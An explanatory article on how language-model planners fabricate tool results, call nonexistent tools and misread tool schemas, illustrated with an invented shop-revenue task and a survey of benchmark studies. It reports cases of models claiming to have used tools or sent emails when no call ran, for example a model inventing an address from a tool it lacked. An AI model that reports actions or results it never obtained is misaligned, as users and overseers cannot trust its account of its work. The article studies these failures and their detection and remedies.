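# How language model planners invent tool results and misread tool interfaces in long plans

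## How a language model plans and calls tools

A large language model is a program that takes in text and produces text. On its own it cannot look up an order or send an email, so developers connect it to *tools*, which are programs such as a database query, a web service or a file command. The model calls a tool by writing a request in an agreed format. A *planner* is a language model that chooses the steps for a task and the tool to call for each. The industry calls the planner and the software around it an agent.

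A planner can make errors that a model answering from memory does not, such as calling a tool that does not exist, requesting the wrong month from a real tool, or reporting the result of a call that never ran. In an invented example, a small shop that sells in dollars asks a planner to query the March orders, add up the revenue, convert it to euros and email the report to the accountant. The planner has four tools, `query_orders`, `add_numbers`, `convert_currency` and `send_email`. The shop had three paid orders in March 2026, for $1,200, $800 and $500, which total $2,500. At 0.90 euros to the dollar, the email should give the revenue as €2,250.

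### The cycle of plan, call and result

The planner never sees the code behind `query_orders`. It sees a *tool schema*, a machine-readable statement of the tool's name, its arguments, their types and the values they allow:

```json
{
  "name": "query_orders",
  "description": "Returns the shop's orders between two dates, at most 100 per call.",
  "parameters": {
    "type": "object",
    "properties": {
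      "start_date": {"type": "string", "description": "First day, YYYY-MM-DD"},
      "end_date": {"type": "string", "description": "Last day, YYYY-MM-DD"},
      "status": {"type": "string", "enum": ["paid", "refunded", "all"]}
    },
    "required": ["start_date", "end_date", "status"]
  }
}
```

The layout follows OpenAI's developer guide *Function calling*, in which `enum` lists the only values an argument may take. According to Anthropic's *How tool use works*, the model receives the schema and the returned result, but never the implementation. This schema doesn't specify whether the end date is included, so a planner has to guess whether the result will cover orders from March 31. Bousetouane (2026) writes in *AI Agents Do Not Fail Alone* that ambiguous names, overlapping tools and missing types can lead an agent to call the wrong tool, skip one it needed, claim to have used one it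 did not, or misread the result.

To get the orders, the planner writes a call:

```json
{"id": "call_1", "name": "query_orders",
 "input": {"start_date": "2026-03-01", "end_date": "2026-03-31", "status": "paid"}}
```

Writing the call does nothing by itself. The *harness*, which is the program around the model, has to read it, run the tool and hand back the *tool result*:

```json
{"call_id": "call_1",
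 "content": {"orders": [{"order": "A-101", "usd": 1200},
                        {"order": "A-102", "usd": 800},
                        {"order": "A-103", "usd": 500}],
             "has_more": false}}
```

A planner can make several calls at once, and the identifier then matches each result to its call, as Anthropic's *Handle tool calls* explains. The whole cycle runs like this:

1. The harness puts the tool schemas and the user's task into the model's context, the text from which the model generates its output.
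2. The model writes a call and stops generating.
3. The harness parses the call (it extracts the tool's name and the arguments) and runs the tool.
4. The harness adds the call and the tool result to the context and sends all of it back to the model.
5. The model writes the next call, and the cycle repeats until the model writes an answer with no call in it.

The loop can also end before the task is finished. Anthropic lists a refusal and a limit on output length among the reasons a model stops, so a harness that treats every stop as a finished task will sometimes pass on an incomplete report. The run's *trace* is the recorded sequence of model outputs, calls and tool results, and anyone who later wants to know where the euro figure came from has to look there.

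A tool result need not be as tidy as the one above. OpenAI tells developers that the result should typically be a string in any format they choose, including plain text or an error code, and that the model will interpret it. The Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting models to tools, lets a tool declare an output schema, which its results must then follow. The standard also distinguishes two kinds of error. A malformed request produces a protocol error, which the harness may withhold from the model. If the tool itself fails, for example because a date is in the wrong format, it returns a result with an error flag, which the harness should show to the model so that the model can correct the call and try again.

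The July 2026 version of the Model Context Protocol (2026) dropped sessions, so each request is now handled independently. A server that has to keep a shopping basket between calls returns an identifier for it, and the planner must copy that identifier correctly into every later call.

How well a language model plans and calls tools depends on both the model and its harness. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of agents on long tasks, reports that the same model completes measurably longer tasks in a better harness. A model's error rate therefore always applies to a particular setup.

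### Why a model can write its own tool results

The model reads calls and results as parts of one text, although the code blocks above show them as separate objects. OpenAI (2025) published the exact text format of its gpt-oss models. In this format, every message opens with a label for its role: system, developer, user, assistant or tool. The developer message contains the schemas, written as a few lines resembling program code. A call is an assistant message addressed to a function's name, and it ends in a marker that signals the harness to stop generation. The harness then runs the function, writes the output into a new message under the function's name, and feeds the whole text, from the schemas to the result, back to the model.

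The model continues that text with whatever is likely to come next. In the examples from which models learn to use tools, a result usually follows a call. So if nothing stops generation at the end of the call, the model can write the result itself.

Hugging Face's *Dummy Agent Library*, a lesson from a course on building agents, shows this happening. The lesson gives Llama 4 Scout, released by Meta in April 2025, a description of a weather tool and asks for the weather in London. The prompt prescribes a format in which an "Observation" follows each call. The model writes a correct call, then writes its own observation (partly cloudy, 12°C) and gives that as the final answer. No tool had run, and the lesson had not yet defined one. The lesson fixes this by stopping generation at the word "Observation", running the function and pasting in the real output (sunny with low temperatures). The pasted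 text goes into the model's own message directly after the call, in the same place as the invented observation.

This is one run in a teaching example, so it gives no failure rate. Interfaces such as Anthropic's close this gap by ending the model's turn at a call and returning the call as a separate block, although some harness designs still let a model answer before its call has run. Stopping at the call also doesn't prevent a planner from ending its turn with a false claim in ordinary prose, such as that it has emailed the accountant, because that sentence contains no call for the harness to detect.

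### One step at a time, or the whole plan first

The pattern of alternating between reasoning and tool calls goes back to *ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022). *ReAct* prompted PaLM-540B, a 2022 Google model, to write a thought and then an action. The model then received an observation, and the cycle repeated. At each step, its context included all its earlier thoughts, actions and observations. For factual questions, it could search Wikipedia, look up text within a page, or finish with an answer.

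Yao and colleagues then compared failed runs on HotpotQA, a set of questions that need facts from more than one article. Invented facts or reasoning accounted for 56% of the failures they examined when the model reasoned without tools, and 0% when it used them. But with tools, reasoning errors rose from 16% to 47% of failures, including runs in which the model repeated the same thoughts and actions in a loop, and another 23% came from searches that returned nothing useful. Overall accuracy was slightly lower with tools, at 27.4% against 29.4%. Looking things up removed one source of error but added several where the model interacted with the tool, a pattern that is still recognisable although the model is long out of date.

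The alternative is to write the whole plan before running any of it. Otani, Bhutani and colleagues (2026), in *Do Agents Need to Plan Step-by-Step?*, set out the difference formally. Let $q$ be the user's question, $a_i$ the $i$-th call and $o_i$ its result. A step-by-step planner chooses each call from everything so far:

$$a_t \sim \pi(q, a_1, o_1, \ldots, a_{t-1}, o_{t-1})$$

Here $\pi$ is the model's way of choosing calls. A whole-plan planner generates all its calls, $(a_1, \ldots, a_T) \sim \pi(q)$, from the question alone, and the harness runs them in order. If call $k$ fails, the planner writes a new plan from the question and the results up to $o_k$.

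Otani and colleagues tested both ways of planning on questions over structured databases and over Wikipedia, with GPT-4.1-mini, GPT-5-mini, Qwen3-235B-A22B and Gemini-3-Flash. Neither was consistently more accurate. On the GrailQA database questions, Gemini-3-Flash got 84.5% right with whole plans and 69.1% step by step, while GPT-4.1-mini scored about the same either way. On the Wikipedia questions, Qwen3 did better step by step, with 61.5% against 51.7%. Step-by-step planning usually used two to three times as many input tokens, because the harness resends the schemas and the history at every step. Looping also recurred. Gemini-3-Flash repeated an identical call on 29.3% of the GrailQA questions when planning step by step, against 1.9% with whole plans.

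These tasks were well-defined lookups, and Otani and colleagues expect step-by-step planning to keep an advantage in exploratory tasks. In these experiments, the planner made a new plan only after a call had visibly failed. Suppose the shop had 240 orders in March and `query_orders` returned the first 100, with `has_more` set to true. No call has failed, so a plan written in full beforehand would continue, adding up 100 orders, converting the sum and emailing it. A step-by-step planner would have the flag in its context before adding up the orders, though it might still fail to use it.

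### Skills

Some planners choose among *skills* rather than tools. In robotics, a skill is a named routine that the robot can perform, such as grasping a cup. The planner proposes a step in words, and the system has to check that the robot can do it. SayCan, an early system that Chen and colleagues describe, weights each proposed step by a learned estimate of whether the robot can carry it out.

In agent software, a skill is roughly a packaged procedure. *SoK* (2026), an overview of the subject, defines it as a reusable, callable module with its own conditions for starting and stopping, and contrasts it with a tool, which performs a single operation through a fixed interface. *A Comprehensive Survey on Agent Skills* (2026) describes something more like a folder containing an instruction document, supporting files such as scripts and templates, and a statement of when to use them. The shop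 might have a "monthly revenue report" skill with instructions on how to treat refunds and which exchange rate to apply.

A skill is a kind of tool in that the planner chooses it by its name and description. The planner can choose the wrong skill, or expect the right one to do more than it does. The comparison with a tool is less exact for a skill that only loads instructions into the context, because the planner must still make the calls itself.

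### Where errors enter

An error can enter the March task at five points. What the harness can notice differs from one to the next:

| Point | Example in the March task | What the harness sees |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of tool | The planner calls `get_march_revenue`, which does not exist | An unknown name, which it can reject |
| Arguments | The planner asks for March 2025 | A valid call and a normal result |
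| Execution | `send_email` returns "ok", but the message never leaves the outbox | A success |
| Reading of the result | The planner ignores `has_more: true` and adds up the first 100 orders | A valid next call |
| Final report | The planner writes 2,520 euros, or says it sent an email without calling `send_email` | Ordinary text |

Only the first of these examples produces an obvious error. The outbox case is a *silent failure*, meaning that the call did not do what it was supposed to and returned no sign of an error. The last row shows *fabrication*, which means stating as fact a value or an action that no tool result supports. The term does not imply intent to deceive. Early errors also carry into later steps, because each step takes the previous result as its input, and a longer plan has more steps where an error can start.

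*LLM-based Agents Suffer from Hallucinations* (Lin, Ning and colleagues, 2025) gives the most systematic classification so far, which covers part of this table. It sorts agent errors by the stage at which they arise: reasoning, execution, perception, memory, and communication between agents. It splits execution into selecting a tool, $T_s = \mathrm{Select}(b_t, p_t, \mathcal{T}_{cand})$, and then filling in its arguments to form an action, $a_t = \mathrm{Call}(b_t, p_t, T_s)$. Here $b_t$ is the agent's current picture of the situation, $p_t$ is its plan for the step, and $\mathcal{T}_{cand}$ is the set of available tools, often a shortlist retrieved from a larger collection.

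Each operation has its own type of error. In a *tool selection* error, the agent picks a tool that is irrelevant or does not exist. For example, when asked for sights in Kyoto, the agent calls "get kyoto travel info" although the system's tool is "recommend tourist spots". In a *tool calling* error, the agent picks the right tool but omits arguments, gets them wrong or makes them up, as when it calls "recommend tourist spots" with a language setting that the tool does not have.

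The division is useful for the first two rows of the table and less so for the rest. Lin and colleagues define execution hallucinations as claims to have completed something that never happened, but neither of their two subtypes covers such claims. The division also has no obvious place for a planner that misreads a good text result. The perception category comes closest, but the causes they give for it are mostly faulty sensors and weak encoding of images and sound.

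Other authors use "tool hallucination" for different parts of the cycle:

- In *The Reasoning Trap (2025)* it covers claiming or using a tool that does not exist. It also covers answering the question directly when the answer should have depended on a tool the model did not have.
- *The Semantic Training Gap (2026)* applies it to an invented argument. An agent running on Qwen3-32B made up an identifier for a factory's bonding station, the query matched no rows, and the agent reported that the station's quality was excellent.
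- *ToolHACE (2026)* looks at the answer after a tool has responded. It labels answers that contradict the result, add to it or leave out something the question required, and answers that offer an action no available tool can perform.

A planner that asks for March 2025 and then accurately reports the returned figures has made a tool calling error under Lin and colleagues' definition. *ToolHACE* checks the answer against the tool's response, so the same run can count as correct. Percentages from studies that use the term differently are therefore not directly comparable.

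## Calls to tools that do not exist or cannot do the job

Suppose the shop's developer removes `convert_currency` but leaves the task unchanged. The planner can still query the March orders and add them up, but no tool can convert the $2,500 total to euros. The planner might call a tool that does not exist, such as `get_exchange_rate`, or misuse a real one, for instance by searching the order records for an exchange rate. Or it might skip the call and email the accountant a euro figure based on a rate from its training data. The shop would want the planner to give the total in dollars and note that it could not convert it, or to ask which rate to use.

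The harness can catch only one of these mistakes, the call to `get_exchange_rate`. A bad call does not always ruin a run, since the planner may read the error message and try something else. *StateMirror* (2026) found at least one hallucinated tool call in 43.9% of 4,398 runs by coding agents. The share was 46.6% among failed runs and 32.3% among successful ones. *StateMirror* links these calls to agents' weak grasp of their environment, so the count probably includes many calls to tools that do exist.

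### Testing planners without the tool they need

To isolate the problem, researchers give a model a task that requires a particular tool, then withhold that tool. *ToolBeHonest* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) is an early benchmark for diagnosing hallucination in models that use tools. For a simpler test in *The Reasoning Trap*, Chenlong Yin and colleagues had ChatGPT-4o write requests for 349 tools. Human reviewers then removed any request that a model could partly answer from memory, which left 296 tools.

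Each tool appears in two tests. In the no-tool test, the user asks for the tool by name, but the model has no tools. In the distractor test, the user describes a job without naming a tool, and the model has one irrelevant tool, such as a calculator for a question about the weather. Another model, DeepSeek-R1, judges the answers and counts invented tools, direct answers, and any use of the distractor as hallucinations.

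In one case, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small model, was asked to find the Blue Elephant Restaurant with a tool called `get_restaurant_address`. The model replied that it had used the tool and gave the address as 123 Delicious St, Foodville, USA.

If a test contained only impossible tasks, a model that refused every request would get a perfect score. *AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by building tasks in pairs. One version is possible, and the other differs in a single respect that should make the agent decline or ask a question. The agent has to handle both versions correctly, so an agent that always acts or always refuses scores zero.

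Liu and colleagues tested 17 models, the newest from spring 2026, on eight kinds of problem. Problems with insufficient tools were the easiest. Models got an average of 67% of those pairs right, against 28% for conflicting evidence. Gemini 3.1 Pro got 96.7% of the insufficient-tools pairs right, Claude Opus 4.7 80.0%, GPT-5.5 75.4% and GPT-4o 38.0%. Some of the errors were failures to complete the possible version. In pairs where they did complete it, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 always declined the impossible version, while GPT-5.5 declined it 77.8% of the time and Gemini 3 Flash 52.4%. Each kind of problem had only 30 to 39 pairs and each model ran once, so gaps of a few points mean little.

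The choice of distractors also affects how hard such a test is. Few planners should confuse a calculator with a weather service, but *ToolChoiceConfusion* (2026) uses distractors that are easier to choose by mistake, such as `create_event` when the task is to change an existing event, `update_event` before the planner has the event's identifier, and the near-duplicates `search_emails` and `search_email_ids`.

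### Does training for reasoning make it worse?

Yin and colleagues tested whether training a model to reason makes it more likely to hallucinate tools. They used reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many tasks and training strengthens the behavior that earned rewards. In their main experiment, they trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to reason in writing and then call tools on synthetic tasks. Its average reward on those tasks rose from 0.22 to 0.45, but its hallucination rate also rose, from 34.8% to 90.2% in the no-tool test and from 54.7% to 100% in the distractor test.

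General damage to the model doesn't seem to explain this. Its scores on two instruction-following tests fell by less than three points, and its score on a separate tool-calling test rose from 13.6 to 23.5. A developer who looked only at ordinary tool-calling scores would have concluded that the training had worked.

The rates may have risen partly because the tools supplied were always enough to solve the training tasks, so the model was never rewarded for declining. This cannot fully explain the increase, because the same training without the written reasoning raised the rates far less, and training on school mathematics problems, which involve no tools, also raised both rates.

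Yin and colleagues then compared existing models with versions that reason more, either because of further training or because the user had switched on a "thinking" mode:

| Model | No tool: standard → reasoning | Distractor: standard → reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 34.8% → 74.3% | 54.7% → 78.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 62.5% → 96.3% | 99.7% → 100% |
| Qwen3-4B (2507) | 3.4% → 29.4% | 24.0% → 32.1% |
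| Qwen3-8B | 4.1% → 5.4% | 36.2% → 56.8% |
| Qwen3-32B | 5.1% → 8.8% | 46.6% → 50.7% |
| Qwen3-235B (2507) | 3.7% → 6.1% | 23.3% → 30.7% |
| DeepSeek-671B (V3 → R1) | 10.8% → 17.6% | 33.8% → 42.6% |
| Kimi-K2 | 1.0% → 4.4% | 15.5% → 21.3% |

Every pair moves in the same direction, which is fairly strong evidence for a link in these models, but the size of the effect is much less consistent. For Qwen3-8B, the no-tool increase is from 12 hallucinated answers to 16, out of 296. The distractor rates may be too high because the prompt explains how to call functions and never mentions declining. Each request needs only one step, so these rates don't measure failure in long plans.

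Later work addresses the question but does not repeat the experiment. *Fabrication After Tool Failure* (2026) cites two studies in which larger models and training for reasoning did not make abstention reliable. Liu and colleagues found almost no relationship between skill at completing tasks and skill at declining them, with an average correlation of -0.10 across versions of the same task. Newer Claude and Gemini models improved mainly by declining more accurately, while newer GPT-5 and DeepSeek models got better at acting and worse at declining. These findings do not isolate the effect of reasoning, but they suggest that the outcome depends on how a developer trains the model, since some very capable models almost always notice a missing tool.

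Yin and colleagues also tried to fix the problem. Telling the trained model not to use tools it hadn't been given only lowered the no-tool rate from 90.2% to 87.5%. Direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of answers with one marked as better, helped more. In the better answers, the model admitted when a tool was missing but used the tool when it was available, so that it would not learn to refuse everything. DPO lowered the no-tool rate to 55.8% and the distractor rate to 71.4%, but it also lowered the reward on tool tasks from 0.45 to 0.34.

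Results from one training method on one 7-billion-parameter model are not enough to support the paper's conclusion that reducing hallucination "unavoidably degrades utility". After DPO, the model earned more reward than it had before any of this training (0.34 against 0.22), though it also hallucinated more.

### Giving the planner another option

Relign, a training method from 2024, gives reason to doubt that the trade-off is unavoidable. In *Reducing Tool Hallucination via Reliability Alignment*, its designers Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) divide tool errors into selection and usage errors. This is much like Lin and colleagues' split between choosing a tool and filling in its arguments, except that they also count pointless repeats of an earlier call as selection errors. They argue that a planner that can only call tools is bound to go wrong when no tool fits, so they added two actions: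 `ChangeTools`, to look for a different tool, and `TalkToUser`, to ask for missing information.

Training had two stages. Xu and colleagues took 10,000 tasks and left 4,000 alone. In 3,000 they swapped the tools for unsuitable ones, and in another 3,000 they removed details that the call needed. The model learned to answer the altered tasks with `ChangeTools` or `TalkToUser`. In the second stage it attempted the tasks itself, with ten samples per round, and GPT-4o sorted the samples. DPO then taught the model this order of preference:

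$$A_{\text{correct}} > A_{\text{indecisive}} > A_{\text{hallucinated}}$$

One of the two new options is an indecisive action. It ranks below a correct call, which discourages the model from always deferring.

The test set had 348 solvable tasks, 348 with unsuitable tools and 262 with missing details. Relign cut the share of hallucinated calls from 50.8% to 14.6% for Llama-3.1-8B, which already had some training on tool use, and from 49.2% to 17.6% for Qwen2.5-7B. GPT-4o's share was 8.3% without Relign. The share of tasks Llama-3.1-8B passed without relying on a hallucinated call rose from 65.3% to 77.2% with Relign.

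Most of the improvement seems to come from learning that the new actions exist. The first stage alone brought Llama down to 23.4%, while preference training alone lowered it only to 46.1%.

Relign also improved results on the solvable tasks, so reducing hallucinations did not make the model less useful in this test. But the conditions were favourable, because the impossible test tasks were altered in the same ways as the training tasks, and GPT-4o both sorted the training samples and graded the test. On a separate set of tools not used in training, hallucination fell by only about three to five percentage points, from around 10%.

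### Reading the model's activations

Another approach is to leave the planner unchanged and try to detect a bad call from the model's activations before the harness runs it. Activations are the numbers that the model's layers compute while processing text. Yin and colleagues had found a weak signal in them. A simple classifier reading the later layers could tell hallucinated answers from correct ones about 14 percentage points better than chance.

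Healy, Srinivasan and colleagues (2026), in *Internal Representations as Indicators of Hallucinations in Agent Tool Selection*, built a detector on this idea. When the model writes a call, the detector reads the final layer's activations at the start of the tool's name, across the arguments and at the closing bracket. A small neural network converts them into a probability that the call is wrong. If it exceeds a threshold, the harness can block the call, ask the user or have the model try again. The detector uses activations the model has already computed, so it adds very little time.

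Healy and colleagues built training examples from conversations in an existing dataset, mostly about calculations such as loan payments and body mass index. They hid the reference call, had the model write its own, and labelled the model's call a hallucination if its tool or arguments differed from the reference. This label is crude because it counts a different but equally good call as wrong. It also doesn't separate the kinds of bad call, so the results include no separate rate for calls to tools that do not exist.

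The detector was 86% accurate for GPT-OSS-20B, 73% for Llama-3.1-8B and 74% for a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. These figures overstate how well it works. About 76% of GPT-OSS-20B's calls were correct, so a detector that flagged nothing would have been 76% accurate. For Qwen, flagging nothing would have been 83% accurate, which is better than the detector did. The share of hallucinated calls it caught is more useful: 53% for GPT-OSS-20B, 61% for Llama and 62% for Qwen. About two out of three calls it flagged for Qwen were actually correct.

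Running the model three times and checking whether its calls agreed worked better on two of the models. This method caught 79% of hallucinated calls for GPT-OSS-20B and 73% for Llama, with almost no false alarms, but only about 45% for Qwen. Its drawback is that it requires extra runs.

An activation detector also needs access to the model's internal activations, which developers have when they run an open-weight model but not when they use a closed model through an ordinary interface. Each model needs its own detector. The one described here reads the text of a call, so it cannot catch a planner that reports a result without writing a call.

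### Hallucination escape

Tool names change, so a remedy that works only for familiar names has limited use. Qi, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Mitigating Hallucination Escape in Tool-Using LLM Agents*, retested Relign and four other methods with this in mind. For each of about 1,000 requests, they made six versions of the tool list, always including a tool that could do the job. In one example, they renamed `currency_conversion.get_rate` to `fx_historical_lookup` but kept its description, so a planner that still called the old name would be calling a tool that did not exist.

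The table gives the error rates for Llama-3.1-8B. EscapeGuard, in the last column, is the remedy that Qi and colleagues propose.

| Version of the tool list | Unmodified | With Relign | With EscapeGuard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 22.7% | 14.6% | 7.5% |
| Tool renamed | 50.4% | 55.2% | 8.6% |
| Description rewritten | 31.5% | 34.1% | 8.1% |
| Arguments renamed* | 46.1% | 44.7% | 29.5% |
| All three changed* | 59.6% | 64.2% | 25.4% |
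| Similar tools added | 38.0% | 41.3% | 24.3% |
| Mean | 41.4% | 42.4% | 17.2% |

*These rows also count errors in the arguments. The others count only wrong or nonexistent tools.

Relign lowers the error rate on the original list but raises it on four of the five altered versions. Qi and colleagues call this *hallucination escape*, which they define as lowering the error rate on some versions and raising it on others, with a mean across versions no lower than the unmodified model's. All five methods showed it on both Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3.5-9B. On average, they lowered the error rate by 8.0 percentage points on the original version and raised it by a total of 13.5 points across the other five. The mean rose by only 0.2 to 2.0 points, so it is fairer to say that the benefit vanished than that the methods did serious harm.

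Newer models make fewer errors, but their error rates still rise after the renaming. With reasoning switched off, GPT-6.1 Sol chose a wrong or nonexistent tool on 3.9% of requests with the original list and 19.6% after the renaming. For Kimi K3, the figures were 4.9% and 26.7%.

The explanation that Qi and colleagues offer is that models have favourite tool names. They removed the tool list altogether, sampled ten calls for each request $q$, and measured how often the most common tool came up:

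$$S(q) = \max_t \frac{1}{10}\sum_{j=1}^{10} \mathbf{1}[t_j = t]$$

Here $t_j$ is the tool named in sample $j$, and the bracket equals 1 when $t_j$ matches $t$. Averages for six models ranged from 0.61 to 0.78, so a model given no list of tools mostly writes the same name each time. This is harmless when the real tool has that name. When the real tool had a different name, Llama-3.1-8B chose wrongly on 18.3% of the requests where its preference was weakest and 79.0% of those where it was strongest.

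All five methods strengthened these preferences, and the ones that strengthened them most also raised the mean error most. Some evidence suggests that this link is causal. One method, LinSteer, adds a fixed set of numbers to the model's activations. When Qi and colleagues removed the part of those numbers that aligned with the model's existing preferences, LinSteer kept most of its gain on the original list and the escape disappeared.

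EscapeGuard tries to make the model pay more attention to the list it actually has. Before the model picks a tool, a small classifier reads its activations and estimates the probability $P$ that its preference conflicts with the list. If $P$ is above 0.6, EscapeGuard raises the attention score $z$ of the tool names and descriptions, which makes them count for more in what the model writes next:

$$\tilde{z} = z + 1.8 \cdot \frac{P - 0.6}{1 - 0.6}$$

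Once the model has chosen a tool, the same procedure directs attention to that tool's schema. Below the threshold, nothing changes. The procedure adds 4% to 6% to the running time and, like the activation detector, requires access to the model's internals.

EscapeGuard lowered the error rate on every version of the list for both models, although similar-looking tools remained a problem. RoTTuning, which trains models on altered tool names, was less effective. It lowered Llama's mean error by 5.6 points but increased errors when descriptions changed or similar tools appeared. The tests covered single requests, so EscapeGuard's performance over a long plan is unknown.

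The six versions always included a suitable tool, so Qi and colleagues also tested the models on the 348 tasks from Relign's test set in which no tool fits and any call is a mistake. Llama-3.1-8B made a call on 41.3% of them by itself and on 29.6% with EscapeGuard. For Qwen3.5-9B, the rate fell from 37.4% to 26.3%.

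## Misread tool names, arguments and boundaries

A planner can also fail with a tool that exists and suits the task, because the same action can take many forms in a schema. The shop's developer could merge all four tools into one and turn the choice between them into an argument:

```json
{
  "name": "shop",
  "parameters": {
    "type": "object",
    "properties": {
      "operation": {"type": "string",
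        "enum": ["query_orders", "add_numbers", "convert_currency", "send_email"]},
      "arguments": {"type": "object", "properties": {
        "start_date": {"type": "string"}, "end_date": {"type": "string"},
        "status": {"type": "string", "enum": ["paid", "refunded", "all"]},
        "numbers": {"type": "array"}, "amount": {"type": "number"},
        "to_currency": {"type": "string"},
        "recipient": {"type": "string"}, "body": {"type": "string"}}}
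    },
    "required": ["operation", "arguments"]
  }
}
```

Or the developer could split `query_orders` into three tools, one for each value of `status`. This is the one for paid orders:

```json
{
  "name": "query_orders__status_paid",
  "parameters": {
    "type": "object",
    "properties": {
      "start_date": {"type": "string"}, "end_date": {"type": "string"}
    },
    "required": ["start_date", "end_date"]
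  }
}
```

To get the March orders, the planner would write the first of these calls for the merged tool, or the second for the split one:

```json
{"name": "shop", "input": {"operation": "query_orders", "arguments":
  {"start_date": "2026-03-01", "end_date": "2026-03-31", "status": "paid"}}}

{"name": "query_orders__status_paid", "input":
  {"start_date": "2026-03-01", "end_date": "2026-03-31"}}
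```

The harness can translate either call into the original `query_orders` call, and the same three orders come back. But a model that handles one form well may fail almost completely with another. Liu, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Action-Space Shaping for LLM Agents*, call this *schema bias*: systematic differences in success between schemas that offer the same actions. (This is a different team from the one that built AgentAbstain.)

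### Nine ways to rewrite a schema

Liu and colleagues start from an original schema and rewrite it with nine operators, in three families:

- **Tool boundaries.** *Merge* combines several tools into one, and *split* divides one tool by the values of an argument.
- **The presentation of a single tool.** *Nest* puts a tool's arguments inside an object, *rename* changes its name, *strip* removes the descriptions and *reorder* changes the order of the arguments.
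- **The number of calls.** *Transaction* makes the planner open a transaction, write each argument in a separate call and then commit. *Reference resolution* makes it exchange a value for an identifier before the main call. *Schema discovery* hides the tools until the planner asks for a list of them.

Each task comes with a list of actions that solves it. To check a rewritten schema, the test software writes those actions as calls in the new schema, runs them and translates them back. The schema passes only if the actions match the originals and lead to the same end state. About 50,000 such checks found three programming errors before any model was tested, and none afterwards.

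The test has 2,748 tasks in 12 simulated domains, such as thermostats, calendars and robot vacuums. Each task is a single message that needs one to six calls, so the plans are short. A run succeeds only if the planner carries out exactly the required actions. If a call does not fit the schema, the harness rejects it with an error message and the planner can try again.

Nine open-weight models, with 4 to 35 billion parameters, used all 32 schemas (the original and 31 variants). Two more models, GPT-6 Luna and GLM-5.3-Flash, used 13 of the schemas through their developers' interfaces in September 2026.

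### What the rewriting costs

Success ranged from 0% to 97% across the models and schemas, though the two extremes may come from different models. Gemma-4-12B alone fell from 79% with the original schema to 0% with one of the merged schemas. GPT-6 Luna and GLM-5.3-Flash each varied by 32 points, and both did worst with schemas that listed the tools of all 12 domains at once.

Merging usually did more harm than splitting, and the layout of the merged tool's arguments mattered a great deal. The *flat* layout gives every operation its own labelled arguments. The *nested* layout puts the arguments of all operations into one shared object, as in the `shop` example. In the *union* layout, each operation has its own object, and the planner chooses an operation by filling in one of them. The table shows the change in success, in percentage points, when all of a domain's tools become one:

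| Model | Success with original schema | Flat | Nested | Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 77% | -41 | -45 | -74 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 77% | -70 | -73 | -74 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 53% | -17 | -19 | -36 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 76% | -1 | -33 | -22 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 74% | -5 | -28 | -24 |
| Gemma-4-12B | 79% | -79 | -55 | -3 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 84% | -1 | -64 | -2 |

Liu and colleagues report a median loss of 19 points from full merging with the flat layout. The nested layout lowered every model's score by between 19 and 73 points. No layout worked well for every model. Gemma-4-12B failed completely with the flat layout, which Qwen3.5-27B handled almost perfectly.

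Putting a single tool's arguments inside an object changed success by at most 4 points, so nesting by itself is not the problem. The merged `shop` schema also doesn't specify that `status` belongs to `query_orders` and `recipient` to `send_email`, so part of the drop in success may come from guessing rather than misreading. Such guessing cannot explain Gemma-4-12B's score of zero, because the flat layout labels each argument with its operation.

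Which tools a developer merges also matters. With 12 merged tools covering all 168 actions, Llama-3.1-8B succeeded on 60% of tasks when each tool held related actions and on 14% when the grouping was random. Splitting tools did little damage, even when it produced about ten times as many.

Coding agents show a similar pattern. According to *Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories* (2026), Grok-4.20 performs poorly with a single tool for viewing and editing files and better with separate tools that offer the same functions.

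Spreading one action over several calls was the hardest change for most of the older models. Qwen3-4B fell from 77% to 28% with transactions and to 7% with schema discovery, while the newer Qwen3.5 models scored between 75% and 84% on both. In a separate test of 160 tasks, replacing one lookup with a chain of three lowered Qwen3-4B's success rate by 86 percentage points. Extra calls did not always lower scores, since models that could follow reference resolution did as well as before or better.

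The same changes also lowered scores when Liu and colleagues rewrote the tools of existing benchmarks. On the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL), a widely used test of tool calls, Qwen3.5-27B lost 67 of its 73 points after full merging, compared with only one point in the simulated domains. The harness for the existing benchmarks dropped invalid calls without returning an error message or allowing a retry, which may account for some of the difference.

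### Visible and silent failures

Liu and colleagues sorted the failed runs into seven types. A program checks the rules in the order below and assigns the first that fits:

| Failure | What happened | Visible or silent |
|---|---|---|
| Livelock | The planner retried or asked questions until it ran out of turns | Visible |
| Transaction handle | It wrote to a transaction it had not opened, or never committed one | Visible |
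| Rejected and stuck | The harness rejected a call and the planner did not recover | Visible |
| Wrong class | It looked for the operation in the wrong group of tools | Visible |
| Under-execution | It skipped required actions | Silent |
| Over-execution | It repeated actions or added unnecessary ones | Silent |
| Wrong arguments | It called the right tools with wrong values | Silent |

In the March task, a planner that calls `query_orders` directly when only `shop` exists gets an error. If it calls `shop` for all orders instead of only paid ones, it gets a normal result that includes refunds.

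Different models tended to fail in the same way under a given schema. Fully merged tools mostly led to rejected calls, and transactions mostly led to broken handles. Schema discovery mostly led to silent errors in the arguments, where the planner followed the new procedure but still did the wrong thing. Some errors depended on the model instead of the schema. For example, Qwen2.5-7B carried out too many actions under almost every schema.

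These labels are better for comparing schemas than for explaining a single run. When three other language models labelled 150 failed runs without seeing the program's label, at least two agreed on the label for 88% of the runs. They never chose two of the seven types, because they couldn't see the evidence for those types. Among the remaining runs with a majority label, that label matched the program's 77% of the time.

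The planner is not always the source of the misreading. Shao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Tool-Mediated Interaction Failures in Agentic GUI Software*, examined 40 open-source applications in which a model operates a web page, a desktop or a phone. They found at least one mismatch between the model's output and the tool schema in 63% of the applications, and at least one change to the meaning of an argument in 25%. These figures are not error rates per call.

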